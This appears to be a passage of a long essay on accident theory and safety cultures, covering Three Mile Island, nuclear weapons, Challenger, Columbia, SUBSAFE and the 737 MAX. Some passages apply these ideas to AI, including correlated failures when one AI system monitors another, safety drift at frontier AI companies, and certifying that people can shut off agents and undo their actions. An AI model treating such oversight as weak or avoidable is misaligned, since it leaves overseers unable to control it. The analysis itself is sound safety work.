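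Perrow thought that adding safety devices, the obvious remedy, also makes a system more complex. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that builders had installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. At Three Mile Island, the staff didn't trust one backup cooling system because its seals might leak, and this contributed to a supervisor's decision to vent radioactive gas instead. Extra devices can also encourage people to run a system harder because they feel protected.

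Reorganising the staff doesn't solve the problem either, as a *Book Review* of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* explains. Operators of a complex system need the freedom to act on their own judgement when something unexpected happens. In a tightly coupled system, however, one operator's action immediately affects everyone else, so somebody at the centre needs to coordinate them. An organisation that is good at giving operators freedom tends to be bad at coordinating them, and vice versa.

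Perrow concluded that no amount of training, design or warning could rule out another such accident, and that society should give up the systems whose accidents would be catastrophic. He counted at least 16 earlier serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear power and expected about 16 more over the next five years, which he reckoned as 400 reactor-years of operation, or one for every 25 reactor-years. This forecast is unusually specific for a structural theory, but "near accident" is a loose enough term that a supporter and a critic could arrive at very different counts for the same five years.

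### The warning from Davis-Besse

Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, on 24 September 1977, something very similar happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The relief valve stuck open, the pressuriser level rose while pressure in the core fell, and the operators cut the emergency cooling. But the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the operators found the faulty valve before the core was damaged.

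Babcock & Wilcox sent an engineer to investigate. When he returned, he gave a seminar on the operators' mistake and proposed warning every plant with this equipment. His superior, Dunn, took up the proposal. The Commission describes a memo that a senior engineer at the company wrote 13 months before the accident, urging "in the strongest terms" that operators get clear instructions. According to Perrow, the memo went to the customer services division, where a manager called Karrasch said he had passed it to two subordinates, neither of whom remembered seeing it. The engineers kept calling. One of their colleagues then met Karrasch at the water cooler and asked about it. Karrasch said something like "it's okay, no problem" and hurried off to a meeting, leaving his colleague unsure which problem he meant.

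A second warning came from Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. He had worked out on paper how a rising pressuriser level might mislead operators into leaving the core short of water. His report reached the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, in November 1977, and Babcock & Wilcox in April 1978. The NRC did not pass it on. Babcock & Wilcox replied two months before the accident that it had already considered these matters.

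The Commission found that the industry and the regulator habitually raised safety issues, studied them for a while and never resolved them. It also found that the operators were poorly trained, their procedures were confusing, and some key indicators in the control room were hidden from view. The regulator had concentrated on dramatic accidents such as a huge pipe breaking, in which automatic equipment has to respond within moments, and had neglected small, slow ones in which people have to work out what is going on. The commissioners agreed that if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, the accident would have been relatively insignificant. But they didn't think this explained much, since so many organisations had helped to put the operators in that position.

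In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins uses this history against Perrow. He argues that management failures, above all failures to communicate information, readily explain the accident, as they do many other disasters. Three Mile Island is the model case for Perrow's theory, so if it wasn't a normal accident, there may be few normal accidents. Hopkins also observes that Perrow wanted to stop people blaming front-line operators, and that blaming management does this equally well.

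Perrow knew about the warnings, but in his view the memo looks important only because of what happened later. American utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events every year, more than it could analyse. Karrasch told the Commission that communication had not failed and that the memo had a low priority compared with other safety work, some of which the regulator had demanded. Perrow believed him. Some of the company's experts had also doubted the advice to leave the cooling on, because they feared it would fill the pressuriser completely with water.

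A counterfactual helps decide between Hopkins and Perrow. Suppose Karrasch had read the memo properly in the spring of 1978, and the company had told every plant not to cut the emergency cooling just because the pressuriser level was rising. Very little else would have had to be different for this to happen, since several people were already pressing for the warning and the company sent it quickly after the accident.

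It is less certain that the operators would have followed the instruction. The company's training department said that operators already knew not to cut the cooling during a loss of coolant, yet the crew at Davis-Besse had cut it. Perrow adds that the operators at Three Mile Island had to decide before they could know what kind of accident they were in. This is his best objection, but it applies mainly to instructions that depend on a diagnosis. An instruction tied to the pressuriser level would have covered exactly what the operators saw, and they could have followed it by leaving alone pumps that had started automatically. It would probably have worked. Enough water would have kept the core cool that morning whatever else went wrong, so no other cause would have damaged it.

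The accident was probably avoidable, and managers at Babcock & Wilcox and the regulator were best placed to prevent it in 1978. The operators are much harder to blame, because two crews at two plants made the same mistake when they saw the same readings, which suggests that a third crew might well have made it too. But nobody has counted how many equally urgent memos the managers' engineers wrote about dangers that came to nothing, and without that number it is easy to exaggerate how clearly this warning stood out.

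This judgement doesn't refute Perrow's broader claim that some plant would eventually have had an accident of this kind. One detail even supports it, since the new instructions proved dangerous at another plant a few months later and the experts changed them back to something closer to the old ones. The Commission was also "convinced that an accident like Three Mile Island was eventually inevitable", given the deficiencies it had listed. But the commissioners thought that people could correct those deficiencies, whereas Perrow thought that accidents would continue after the corrections.

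### Organisations that rarely fail

Some researchers instead looked for organisations that run hazardous systems with very few accidents. They studied two American aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams. Karlene Roberts, one of the researchers, suggested asking how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but didn't. If the answer is in the tens of thousands, the organisation counts as high-reliability.

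According to high-reliability theory, four practices keep such organisations safe. Their leaders make both safety and performance high priorities, and everyone agrees on this. Their staff can act on their own judgement but share a culture, training and assumptions, which is meant to solve Perrow's conflict between local freedom and central control. The organisations learn from accidents and near misses. They also rely heavily on redundancy, meaning backup equipment and people who check each other's work.

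Dulac and colleagues think that the researchers studied the wrong organisations. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers kept it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, limited what passes between them, and left enough space between aircraft that a controller has time to correct a mistake. The researchers watched the aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay or divert flights in bad weather without much consequence. Safety was also close to being these organisations' whole purpose, whereas a company that sells electricity or software has other goals that often conflict with safety. Roberts's test is also too easy to pass. Almost any hazardous activity could fail at every second, so an organisation could pass the test while killing people regularly. Comparing accident rates for the same activity over the same period would be better.

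But they also criticize Perrow's pessimism. They accept that redundancy can backfire, but object that Perrow treats it as the only way to make a system safer. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary parts, or loosen the connections between parts, and these changes usually make a system simpler. And engineers can limit the damage from accidents they didn't foresee, as lifeboats do regardless of why a ship sinks.

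This seems the most important point in the dispute. If air traffic control is safe because somebody decided to keep aircraft far apart, then tight coupling is partly a choice, which people make because it lets them do more with fewer resources. Perrow may be right that a tightly coupled, complex system will eventually fail, but people may still have chosen to build it that way when they could have built something else.

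### Testing both theories on nuclear weapons

Each theory had been developed on cases that suited it. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal during the Cold War, using formerly classified records. He chose the arsenal because high-reliability theory ought to do well there. Leaders had strong reason to put safety first, since an accident could have killed them too. The military had plenty of money for backup systems, and it could isolate, train and discipline its staff more strictly than any company. If dangerous failures were common even there, other organisations could hardly expect to do better.

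He found many of them, several during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. On the night of 25 October, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a bear climbing the fence and mistook it for an intruder. Officers had warned that Soviet saboteurs might attack before a war, so he shot at it and raised the alarm. At an air base in Wisconsin, the connected alarm gave the signal that war might have begun instead of the one for an intruder. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an official had to drive onto the runway to stop them from taking off.

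Early on 28 October, operators at a radar station picked up an object near Cuba. It was a satellite, but somebody had loaded a test tape simulating a Soviet missile attack at the same moment, so the screen seemed to confirm that a missile was heading for Florida. The station reported an attack to commanders in Colorado. Staff realized the mistake only after the expected time of the explosion had passed without one.

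In both cases a safety measure caused the danger. The military had linked the alarms to protect its bases against sabotage, and it used the tape to make sure that operators could recognise an attack. Perrow's theory predicts such unplanned interactions. The second error happened again seventeen years later, in 1979, when officers mistook a training tape for a massive Soviet attack. This counts against the claim that such organisations learn well from near misses.

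Sagan concluded that good sense, restraint by people outside the organisation and luck had done more than the safety system to prevent disaster. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes him as saying that the military performed worse than the public knew but "with more success than we should have reasonably expected". He attributed the problems to "the inherent limits of organizational safety", not incompetence.

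The usual reply is that no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident. Elise Rowan's chapter in Ahn, Davydov and colleagues' *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (2015) describes a 70-year record without an accidental detonation or an unauthorised or mistaken launch. A defender of high-reliability theory can add that the official on the runway did what the theory recommends when he used his own judgement after the formal system had gone wrong. Sagan credits such escapes more to the common sense of individuals than to the system, but people are more likely to use common sense in an organisation that trains and trusts them.

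The same disagreement arises over an accident in 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them had four safety switches. The break-up and the crash disabled three, and the fourth prevented a nuclear explosion. The switches gave far less protection than four independent ones would have, because the same accident could disable several at once. Suppose that each switch fails once in 100 accidents. If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 100 million accidents. If a crash reliably destroys three of them, all four fail once in 100 accidents.

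A clean record of 70 years is real evidence, though it leaves a wide range of possibilities. If the chance of an accidental detonation had been 7 per cent every year, there would have been less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through 70 years without one (0.93⁷⁰). At 1 per cent a year, the chance of a clean record is about 50 per cent. So the record makes a high constant risk very unlikely and says little about whether the risk was one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. (For an accidental war that killed nearly everyone, even this much is doubtful, because nobody would be left to study the worlds where it happened.)

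Sagan's evidence therefore weakens the strong version of high-reliability theory, which holds that a well-run organisation has its hazards under control. It doesn't show that an accidental detonation is inevitable, because that would require knowing how the risk has changed over time.

### What "sooner or later" requires

As the electricity supplier's 300 agents showed, a small repeated risk makes failure certain in the long run only if it doesn't fall fast enough. To work out how fast is enough, let *p*₁ be the chance of an accident in the first year, *p*₂ the chance in the second year if there was none in the first, and so on. The chance of never having an accident is the product

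(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

As long as every yearly risk is below 100 per cent, this product is zero exactly when the yearly risks add up to infinity. Because 1 − *p* is never larger than e^(−*p*), the product is never larger than e^(−(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + …)), which shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit. Conversely, 1 − *p* is at least e^(−2*p*) whenever *p* is no more than a half. If the sum is finite, only finitely many of the yearly risks can be above a half, and the product stays above zero.

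*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) applied this kind of reasoning to war between nuclear powers. It assumed a starting probability of war and a yearly reduction. If the risk falls by a constant proportion every year, the chance that war ever happens stays below 100 per cent, whatever the starting probability. That chance rises to 100 per cent if the risk doesn't fall, or if the yearly reductions shrink at a constant rate. The calculations showed that the speed of the reduction is especially important.

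Four examples that all start from a risk of 2 per cent show how much depends on the pattern:

| Yearly risk | Chance of an accident within 50 years | Chance of an accident ever |
|---|---|---|
| 2% every year | 64% | 100% |
| 2%, then a tenth lower each year | 18% | 18% |
| 2%, then cuts of 10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on | 37% | 100% |
| 2%, then 2% ÷ 2, 2% ÷ 3, 2% ÷ 4 and so on | 9% | 100% |

In the third row, the improvements gradually stop and the risk settles at about 0.7 per cent a year, which makes an accident certain eventually. An accident is also mathematically inevitable in the fourth row, but the risk over 50 years is the lowest of the four, and the chance of an accident would take about 600 trillion years to reach 50 per cent. So a proof that an accident is inevitable "eventually" may be of no use to an institution, which needs to know the total risk over the period in which it will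 run the system.

According to Perrow's theory, each safety device creates new ways to fail, so these yearly risks will stop falling and an accident will eventually happen. The evidence from nuclear technology is mixed. Two safety changes did not rely on adding another backup. After Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox changed its reactors to shut down whenever the turbine stopped, so that they depended less on the relief valve. In the late 1960s, after several more crashes, the United States stopped keeping bombers with nuclear weapons constantly in the air, which removed the hazard behind the Goldsboro accident.

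Growth can cancel such gains, however. When the Commission reported, the United States had 72 working reactors and another 92 with construction permits. If the industry had finished them all, the risk at each reactor would have had to fall by 56 per cent to keep the total risk the same.

It is also hard to measure the risk of something that has never happened. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks a system into components, estimates how often each one fails, and combines the estimates. Rowan points out that an analyst can leave out a scenario nobody thought of, and can underestimate the risk by treating connected failures as independent. Three Mile Island involved both problems. A falling estimate might therefore mean that a system is getting safer, or only that its engineers have dealt with the failures they have thought of.

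### Applying the theory to AI

A statistical test of Perrow's theory would score many similar plants for complexity and coupling, without looking at their accident records, and then check whether the high-scoring plants had more accidents. But Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, finds the theory's concepts so badly defined that it is unclear which accidents it covers. That could make the test hard to run, because researchers who can't agree on whether a plant is tightly coupled can't test whether tight coupling causes accidents. Hopkins also argues that the theory fits very few accidents, is wrong in some crucial respects and offers little help with policy.

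Anyone who applies the theory to AI faces this problem. Barkett and colleagues discuss Three Mile Island at length in their 2026 paper on AI developers, but they explain it mainly by the habits of the people who ran the plant. Operators had got used to handling small faults informally, without reporting them, until practice was far from the written procedures. Barkett and colleagues call this explanation complementary to Perrow's. In AI, they look for their four mechanisms of drift and don't score systems for complexity or coupling.

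The electricity supplier described earlier shows what such scoring might involve. Its system is interactively complex because the disconnection agent reads a payments file that another department maintains, and neither department knows exactly how the other's changes will affect it. The system is also tightly coupled because the agent acts on four hundred accounts in a night, so an error can lead to hundreds of disconnections before anyone arrives at work. The supplier could add a second AI system to check the first. But if both read the same late file, or run on the same underlying model, they may make the same mistake, like the switches at Goldsboro. Staff may also watch the first agent less closely because they trust the second.

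It could instead make the agent wait two days between choosing an account and cutting it off, and message the customer in the meantime. This would loosen the coupling and work even against errors that nobody at the company has thought of, since families who had paid would have time to call. It would also slow debt collection, so the head of collections, whose bonus depends on it, would have a reason to object.

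## NASA's two shuttle losses and the US Navy's submarine safety programme

NASA's space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February 2003. All seven people aboard each shuttle died. Between the accidents, NASA had changed its senior managers and redesigned the part that failed on Challenger. A single accident such as Three Mile Island can't show whether other people in the same jobs would have made the same mistakes, but two accidents in one organisation come closer. The US Navy is a useful comparison because it also sends crews to places where a leak can kill everyone, yet it has never lost a submarine certified under the safety programme it began in 1963.

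### Warnings about a seal

Each shuttle took off with two boosters made of stacked steel cases filled with solid fuel. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between the cases. If hot gas got past the first ring, the second was supposed to stop it. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, traced the trouble to a 1977 test. Engineers filled a case with water at high pressure and found that the joint opened slightly when it should have closed. That could leave the second ring with nothing to press against.

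Thiokol thought the problem was minor, but engineers at Marshall objected. One of them, Leon Ray, drafted a memo in 1979 that called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The Rogers Commission found no reply to it, and Thiokol apparently never received a copy. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work, and reclassified the joint as a part that had no backup and could destroy the shuttle if it failed. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next flight. Several of the managers involved still believed that the second ring would work in nearly all cases.

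Hot gas first damaged a booster O-ring on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. After it burned two more on a flight in February 1984, Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, calculated that the gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. NASA relied on that small margin to keep flying, and treated damage that the designers had never expected as an accepted risk.

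The damage also became more common. Inspectors found erosion, soot or signs of heating after two of the first nine flights (the boosters from another sank at sea) and after 12 of the next 15. The leak check before each flight was probably part of the reason. Technicians blew air into the joints, and by 1984 they were using four times the original pressure. Engineers at Marshall and Thiokol concluded that the air was making holes in the putty that protected the rings, letting jets of hot gas through. Yet the managers considered it safe to fly with some erosion as long as technicians did the leak check at this high pressure.

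In 1985 inspectors found erosion on a backup O-ring, which meant the primary ring had failed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials responsible for launching Challenger didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected it to be about 26°F at launch the next morning. On the coldest earlier flight, a year before, the joints had been at 53°F, and engineers had found jet-black soot between the rings. Rubber hardens in the cold and fills a gap more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In a conference call that evening, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended that NASA not launch below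 53°F.

George Hardy, a senior manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's advice but wouldn't launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 flights without one, and that the rule might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. Somebody pointed out that gas had also got past a ring at 75°F. Boisjoly was asked to put numbers on his concern but couldn't, because he didn't have the data he had been trying to get since October.

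Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about 30. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they realised nobody was listening. A senior vice-president, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers in the room reversed the recommendation not to launch.

Lund later told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night his team instead tried to prove that the booster would fail, and couldn't. No shuttle had flown with its joints near freezing, so nobody could show whether they would hold. When evidence is incomplete, the outcome depends heavily on who has to prove what. Such uncertainty was usually a reason to stay on the ground, but that night it became a reason to launch.

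The engineers could have made a better case from data they already had. Much of the argument was about two damaged flights, one cold and one warm, which suggested that temperature made little difference. The Rogers Commission's table of all 24 earlier flights shows that all four with joints below 65°F had some damage, compared with 10 of the 19 warmer flights for which there are results. Leaving out the undamaged flights hid this pattern. But the pattern is weaker than it looks, because all four cold flights came after the change in the leak check, and eight of the 11 warmer flights after that change had damage too. The data were a good reason to delay the launch, but they didn't prove that the joint would fail.

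The officials who could have stopped the launch heard none of this. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, had recommended warning Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to. Reinartz and Mulloy phoned Aldrich at about half past eleven that night, but they talked about the ships that would recover the boosters. Aldrich and three other senior officials later testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections, and the launch director said he wouldn't have launched if he had known.

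Aldrich could easily have heard the warning, since two people who knew about it were already on the phone to him. Officials' statements after the accident may reflect hindsight, but Hardy had said during the call itself that he wouldn't overrule the contractor. So people could easily have prevented the launch that morning. Preventing the loss of a shuttle, rather than postponing it, would have taken more than waiting for a warmer day. The same joint would have been on every later flight, and managers had never proposed grounding the shuttle until they had fixed the joint.

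### Normalization of deviance

*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, describes the Rogers Commission's view that managers knew or should have known about the danger, and so failed to prevent a predictable accident. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. She rejected what sociologists call the "amoral calculator" explanation, which goes further than the Commission's view by claiming that managers weighed the astronauts' lives against the schedule and chose the schedule.

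Vaughan attributed this belief to what she called the normalization of deviance. An organisation notices a departure from its safety norms, examines it and decides it is acceptable. When no disaster follows, people treat the departure as normal and judge the next, slightly larger one against the new norm. Each step follows proper procedure, so nobody has to break a rule or feel reckless.

Barkett and colleagues draw their four mechanisms of drift from Vaughan's work and later research, and all four appear in the Challenger record. The launch schedule had already slipped several times, which created production pressure. Mulloy relied on past success as assurance when he cited the 24 earlier flights. There was structural secrecy because Marshall didn't classify the erosion as an anomaly, so Aldrich never learned of it through the anomaly reporting system. Independent oversight was also weak,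 and the Rogers Commission called NASA's safety system "silent".

There is good evidence for Vaughan's view. Boisjoly himself presented a chart that night setting out the case for flying in normal temperatures. An official who signed the 1983 waiver recalled that people thought the boosters were among the least worrying parts of the shuttle. Cold calculation would also have favoured waiting a day, since NASA didn't fly again for 32 months after the accident. A manager who cared only about the schedule, and foresaw such a long stoppage, would have launched only if he thought the chance of disaster was below about 1 in 1,000. (If he really expected the alternative to be a delay until April, he might have accepted a risk of about 1 in 15, so this argument isn't decisive.)

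Normalization explains the years of tolerated O-ring erosion better than it explains the decision made the evening before launch. By then, the engineers who knew the joint best no longer considered the danger normal, and they said so. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers overruled them "to accommodate a major customer". It was also troubled by Marshall's habit of trying to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them upwards. Neither finding implies that anyone knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule. But even managers who sincerely thought the launch was safe chose which advice to follow and whether to tell their superiors about the engineers' concerns.

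### Columbia

After the 1986 accident NASA redesigned the joint, appointed new directors at three of its centres and set up a safety office at headquarters. It didn't give that office the direct authority over safety that the Rogers Commission had recommended, and each centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to its director. In the decade before the second accident, the shuttle programme's budget lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power. In September 2001 a senior official testified that NASA had made the shuttle more than five times safer.

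By then NASA had also learned to tolerate pieces of insulating foam repeatedly breaking off the shuttle's external fuel tank during launch and hitting the vehicle. The design didn't allow for this, but the shuttles returned safely, and managers came to see the damage as something to repair between flights. On 16 January 2003 a piece of foam hit Columbia's left wing and damaged the heat shield.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing but never got them, though military satellites or telescopes might have been able to take them. The engineers were in much the same position as Boisjoly, because they couldn't show that the damage was serious without images, and managers saw no need for images of damage they didn't think was serious. The Vindicator's *NASA culture at fault* reports the investigators' view that managers had become used to accepting such flaws as normal.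 Images might not have saved the crew, since NASA would still have had to improvise a repair or rush another shuttle into space. The more reliable way to prevent the accident was to stop flying until engineers had dealt with the foam.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) held that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". It found that three practices from 1986 had returned: too little concern about unexpected behaviour, a silent safety programme and schedule pressure. According to *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, NASA had assured the Board that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem", but the Board found that this wasn't true in practice. A power that everyone holds only on paper is very different from what Rosenbacke and colleagues want, which is a named person with a tested power.

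The loss of Columbia makes it hard to blame the loss of Challenger on the personalities of Mulloy, Reinartz or Mason. If they had been the whole problem, replacing the managers should have solved it. But Columbia doesn't show that NASA was bound to drift whatever it did, because NASA had carried out only part of the reform, and nobody knows what a safety office with real authority would have done about the foam.

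The Board's report also can't count as independent confirmation of Vaughan's theory, because she wrote most of its chapter on the parallels with Challenger, according to a footnote in *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. In addition, both accidents involved the same type of vehicle. The Board's list of organisational causes, quoted in *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, begins with the compromises NASA made to get the shuttle approved, so a better-run agency might have lost a shuttle too.

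It is also unclear from the flight record whether the reforms helped. NASA lost Challenger on the 25th shuttle flight, then flew 87 missions before the one that ended in Columbia's loss. The longer run of safe flights after Challenger could have been chance, because even at a constant risk of 1 in 50 per flight, the probability of 87 safe missions in a row would have been 17 per cent (0.98⁸⁷).

### How the Navy certifies a submarine

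On 10 April 1963 USS Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear submarine, sank during a deep test dive in the Atlantic with all 129 people on board. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the Navy thinks a pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. In the Navy's account, salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor, and ice blocked the system that should have forced water out of the ballast tanks so that the submarine could rise.

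Thresher had about 3,000 joints of this type. During her last period in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on the understanding that testing must not delay the ship. Of those, 14 per cent were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 joints on board were bad. According to *Invention & Technology's What Sank The Thresher?*, builders had worked to two standards and used the stricter one only for the nuclear power plant.

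Within two months the Navy created a programme called SUBSAFE. It covers only whether a submarine can keep water out and recover from flooding. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The narrow scope limits the number of parts that have to meet SUBSAFE's rules, which probably makes the rules easier to apply without exceptions.

For every part within that boundary, the Navy requires documents showing that the material, work and tests met the requirements. The people who did the work sign for it, and the Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine. Sullivan says that without this evidence the Navy can't certify a submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". According to *NAVSEA's USS Thresher (2023)*, from the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, the records can go back to the mine that produced the metal.

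Three separate authorities then have to agree. The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and compliance with the rules. An engineering authority sets the technical standards and decides on any exceptions, and a safety office audits the work. All three take part in certifying a submarine, and any one of them can stop the process until the problem is resolved. At Marshall, by contrast, the manager responsible for the booster had both imposed the launch constraint and waived it.

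The Navy audits each submarine after construction and after major maintenance. It also audits the organisations that do the work, including contractors and its own headquarters. If NASA had applied rules like these in 1986, Boisjoly wouldn't have needed to prove that the joint would fail. Nobody could produce evidence that a complete joint would work at 31°F, its estimated temperature at launch, and that would have been enough to stop the flight.

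### Does the record show that SUBSAFE works?

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost only USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men on board and was not SUBSAFE-certified. If certified submarines had sunk at the old rate, the chance of losing none in the 40 years before Sullivan's testimony would have been about 1 in 600,000.

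But those 16 losses are a poor baseline. Thirteen happened before the end of the Second World War. Of the other three, USS Cochino sank in 1949 after a battery fire and USS Stickleback in 1958 after a collision, and SUBSAFE is not designed to prevent either kind of accident. That leaves Thresher as the only clearly relevant loss in the 18 years after the war. At a rate of one such loss every 18 years, there would have been about an 11 per cent chance of none in the next 40 years and a 4 per cent chance of none in 60. This is still evidence that submarines became safer, but it relies on a baseline of one accident and is far weaker than the usual comparison suggests.

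The loss of the Scorpion complicates the comparison further. Sullivan says the evidence indicates that SUBSAFE wouldn't have prevented it, but NAVSEA says the submarine sank for unknown reasons. If the cause is unknown, it's hard to be sure that the programme would have made no difference.

Better technology may account for some of the improvement, since losses had already become rarer before 1963. It can't be the whole explanation, because Thresher was the most advanced submarine of its time. Submarines are also easier to test cautiously than shuttles were. Thresher's crew stopped every 100 feet on the way down to check for leaks, whereas a shuttle crew couldn't stop partway through a launch. The Navy was building many similar vessels, while the shuttle was still close to experimental.

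The Navy has no commercial rivals, so it doesn't lose customers when a submarine leaves the shipyard late. This lack of competition matters a great deal for companies that might copy SUBSAFE, but it explains little of the difference between the Navy and NASA. By 2003 most of the pressure on the shuttle programme came from its budget and from deadlines for building the International Space Station. The Navy was under pressure too, as the hurried tests on Thresher show.

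The Columbia investigators named SUBSAFE as one of only three safety programmes that could be models for NASA. Their chairman, Harold Gehman, was a retired admiral (Government Executive, *Investigators say NASA culture partly to blame for shuttle explosion*, 2003). His Navy background doesn't make the comparison wrong. A bigger problem is that the investigators chose their models from programmes that had succeeded, so the comparison can't show how often organisations with similar arrangements fail. NASA had already begun studying the Navy's methods in August 2002, and forty Navy staff were visiting the Kennedy Space Center in Florida the week Columbia launched from there.

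The best evidence about drift comes from inside SUBSAFE. In the mid-1980s, audits and several incidents led the Navy to suspect that standards were slipping. A group of senior experts reviewed the programme, and the Challenger accident made their review more urgent. They found unacceptable complacency "fostered by past success", and people had begun to treat the standards as goals instead of firm requirements. This closely resembles Vaughan's normalization of deviance, which the Navy had created the programme to prevent.

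The Navy caught the problem before it lost a certified submarine. It had people whose job was to look for such lapses, and senior officers acted on what they found. This suggests that drift is common even in well-designed institutions but people can reverse it. The safety office's history complicates the usual account of SUBSAFE's success. The present office became independent only in 1985, so its independence can't explain the clean record of the first 22 years. Sullivan told Congress that staff cuts made him worry about the Navy's ability to keep up its oversight.

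### From shuttles to AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that the four mechanisms are already at work in frontier AI companies. They see production pressure in the competition between these companies and between the United States and China. They also see false assurance when a company treats good benchmark scores as evidence of safety. They cite the break-in at Hugging Face as a sign that this concern is no longer hypothetical.

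The paper's evidence of structural secrecy is the separation between safety teams, product teams and senior leaders, and the resignations of researchers who said their companies put products first. Testers may document a dangerous behaviour but have no power over the release. According to the paper, the loss of independent oversight is the most advanced of the four. Because the expertise comes from building the systems, outsiders fall further behind every year.

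They also claim that AI companies are in a worse position than NASA was, because mechanisms that appeared separately in the historical cases now appear together. The Challenger record doesn't support that reason, since all four mechanisms were present there. Their other reasons are stronger. None of the leading AI companies is much more than a decade old, and engineers understand AI systems less well than they understood a shuttle booster.

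The paper acknowledges limits to the analogy. An engineer can take a booster apart and measure the damage to an O-ring, but there is often no clear line between a worrying anomaly in an AI system and its ordinary behaviour. People in AI safety are also far more aware of these dangers than NASA was in 1986, and some of the companies publish extensively about them. The paper expresses doubt that awareness is enough while the incentives stay the same, but notes that this is hard to verify. It also concedes that it treats companies and governments as more alike than they are.

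The most serious limit is that the evidence fits learning as well as drift, as SUBSAFE illustrates. An outsider who heard in 1985 that auditors were finding faults in SUBSAFE couldn't have known whether the programme was decaying or correcting itself. Resignations and rewritten safety policies at an AI company are just as ambiguous. All three of their historical cases ended in disaster, so none shows an organisation that drifted and then recovered, as the Navy did.

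Some of their recommendations resemble SUBSAFE. They want companies to have independent safety teams and to produce positive evidence of safety before each stage of a release. That evidence would be hard to produce, because AI has no equivalent of a signed weld record to show that a model will behave well. A narrower certificate might be more realistic. It could cover only whether people can cut off a company's agents and undo their actions, with a signed and dated test for every system the agents can reach. It would leave out a great deal, including any harm that is irreversible by the time somebody notices it, but an auditor could check what it does cover.

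## The Boeing 737 MAX and oversight delegated to the manufacturer

American aviation separates safety checks from production less strictly than the Navy's submarine programme does. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner, but it lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. It approved the Boeing 737 MAX this way in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. All 346 people aboard the two aircraft died.

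Much of the evidence about what went wrong comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and they accuse Boeing and the FAA of gambling with public safety. The internal emails and test results they collected are more useful than the accusation.

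### How one sensor brought down an aircraft

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Because a 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the nose pointed too steeply into the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

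The aircraft had a sensor on each side to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights, the sensor in use gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one, until the pilots could no longer recover.

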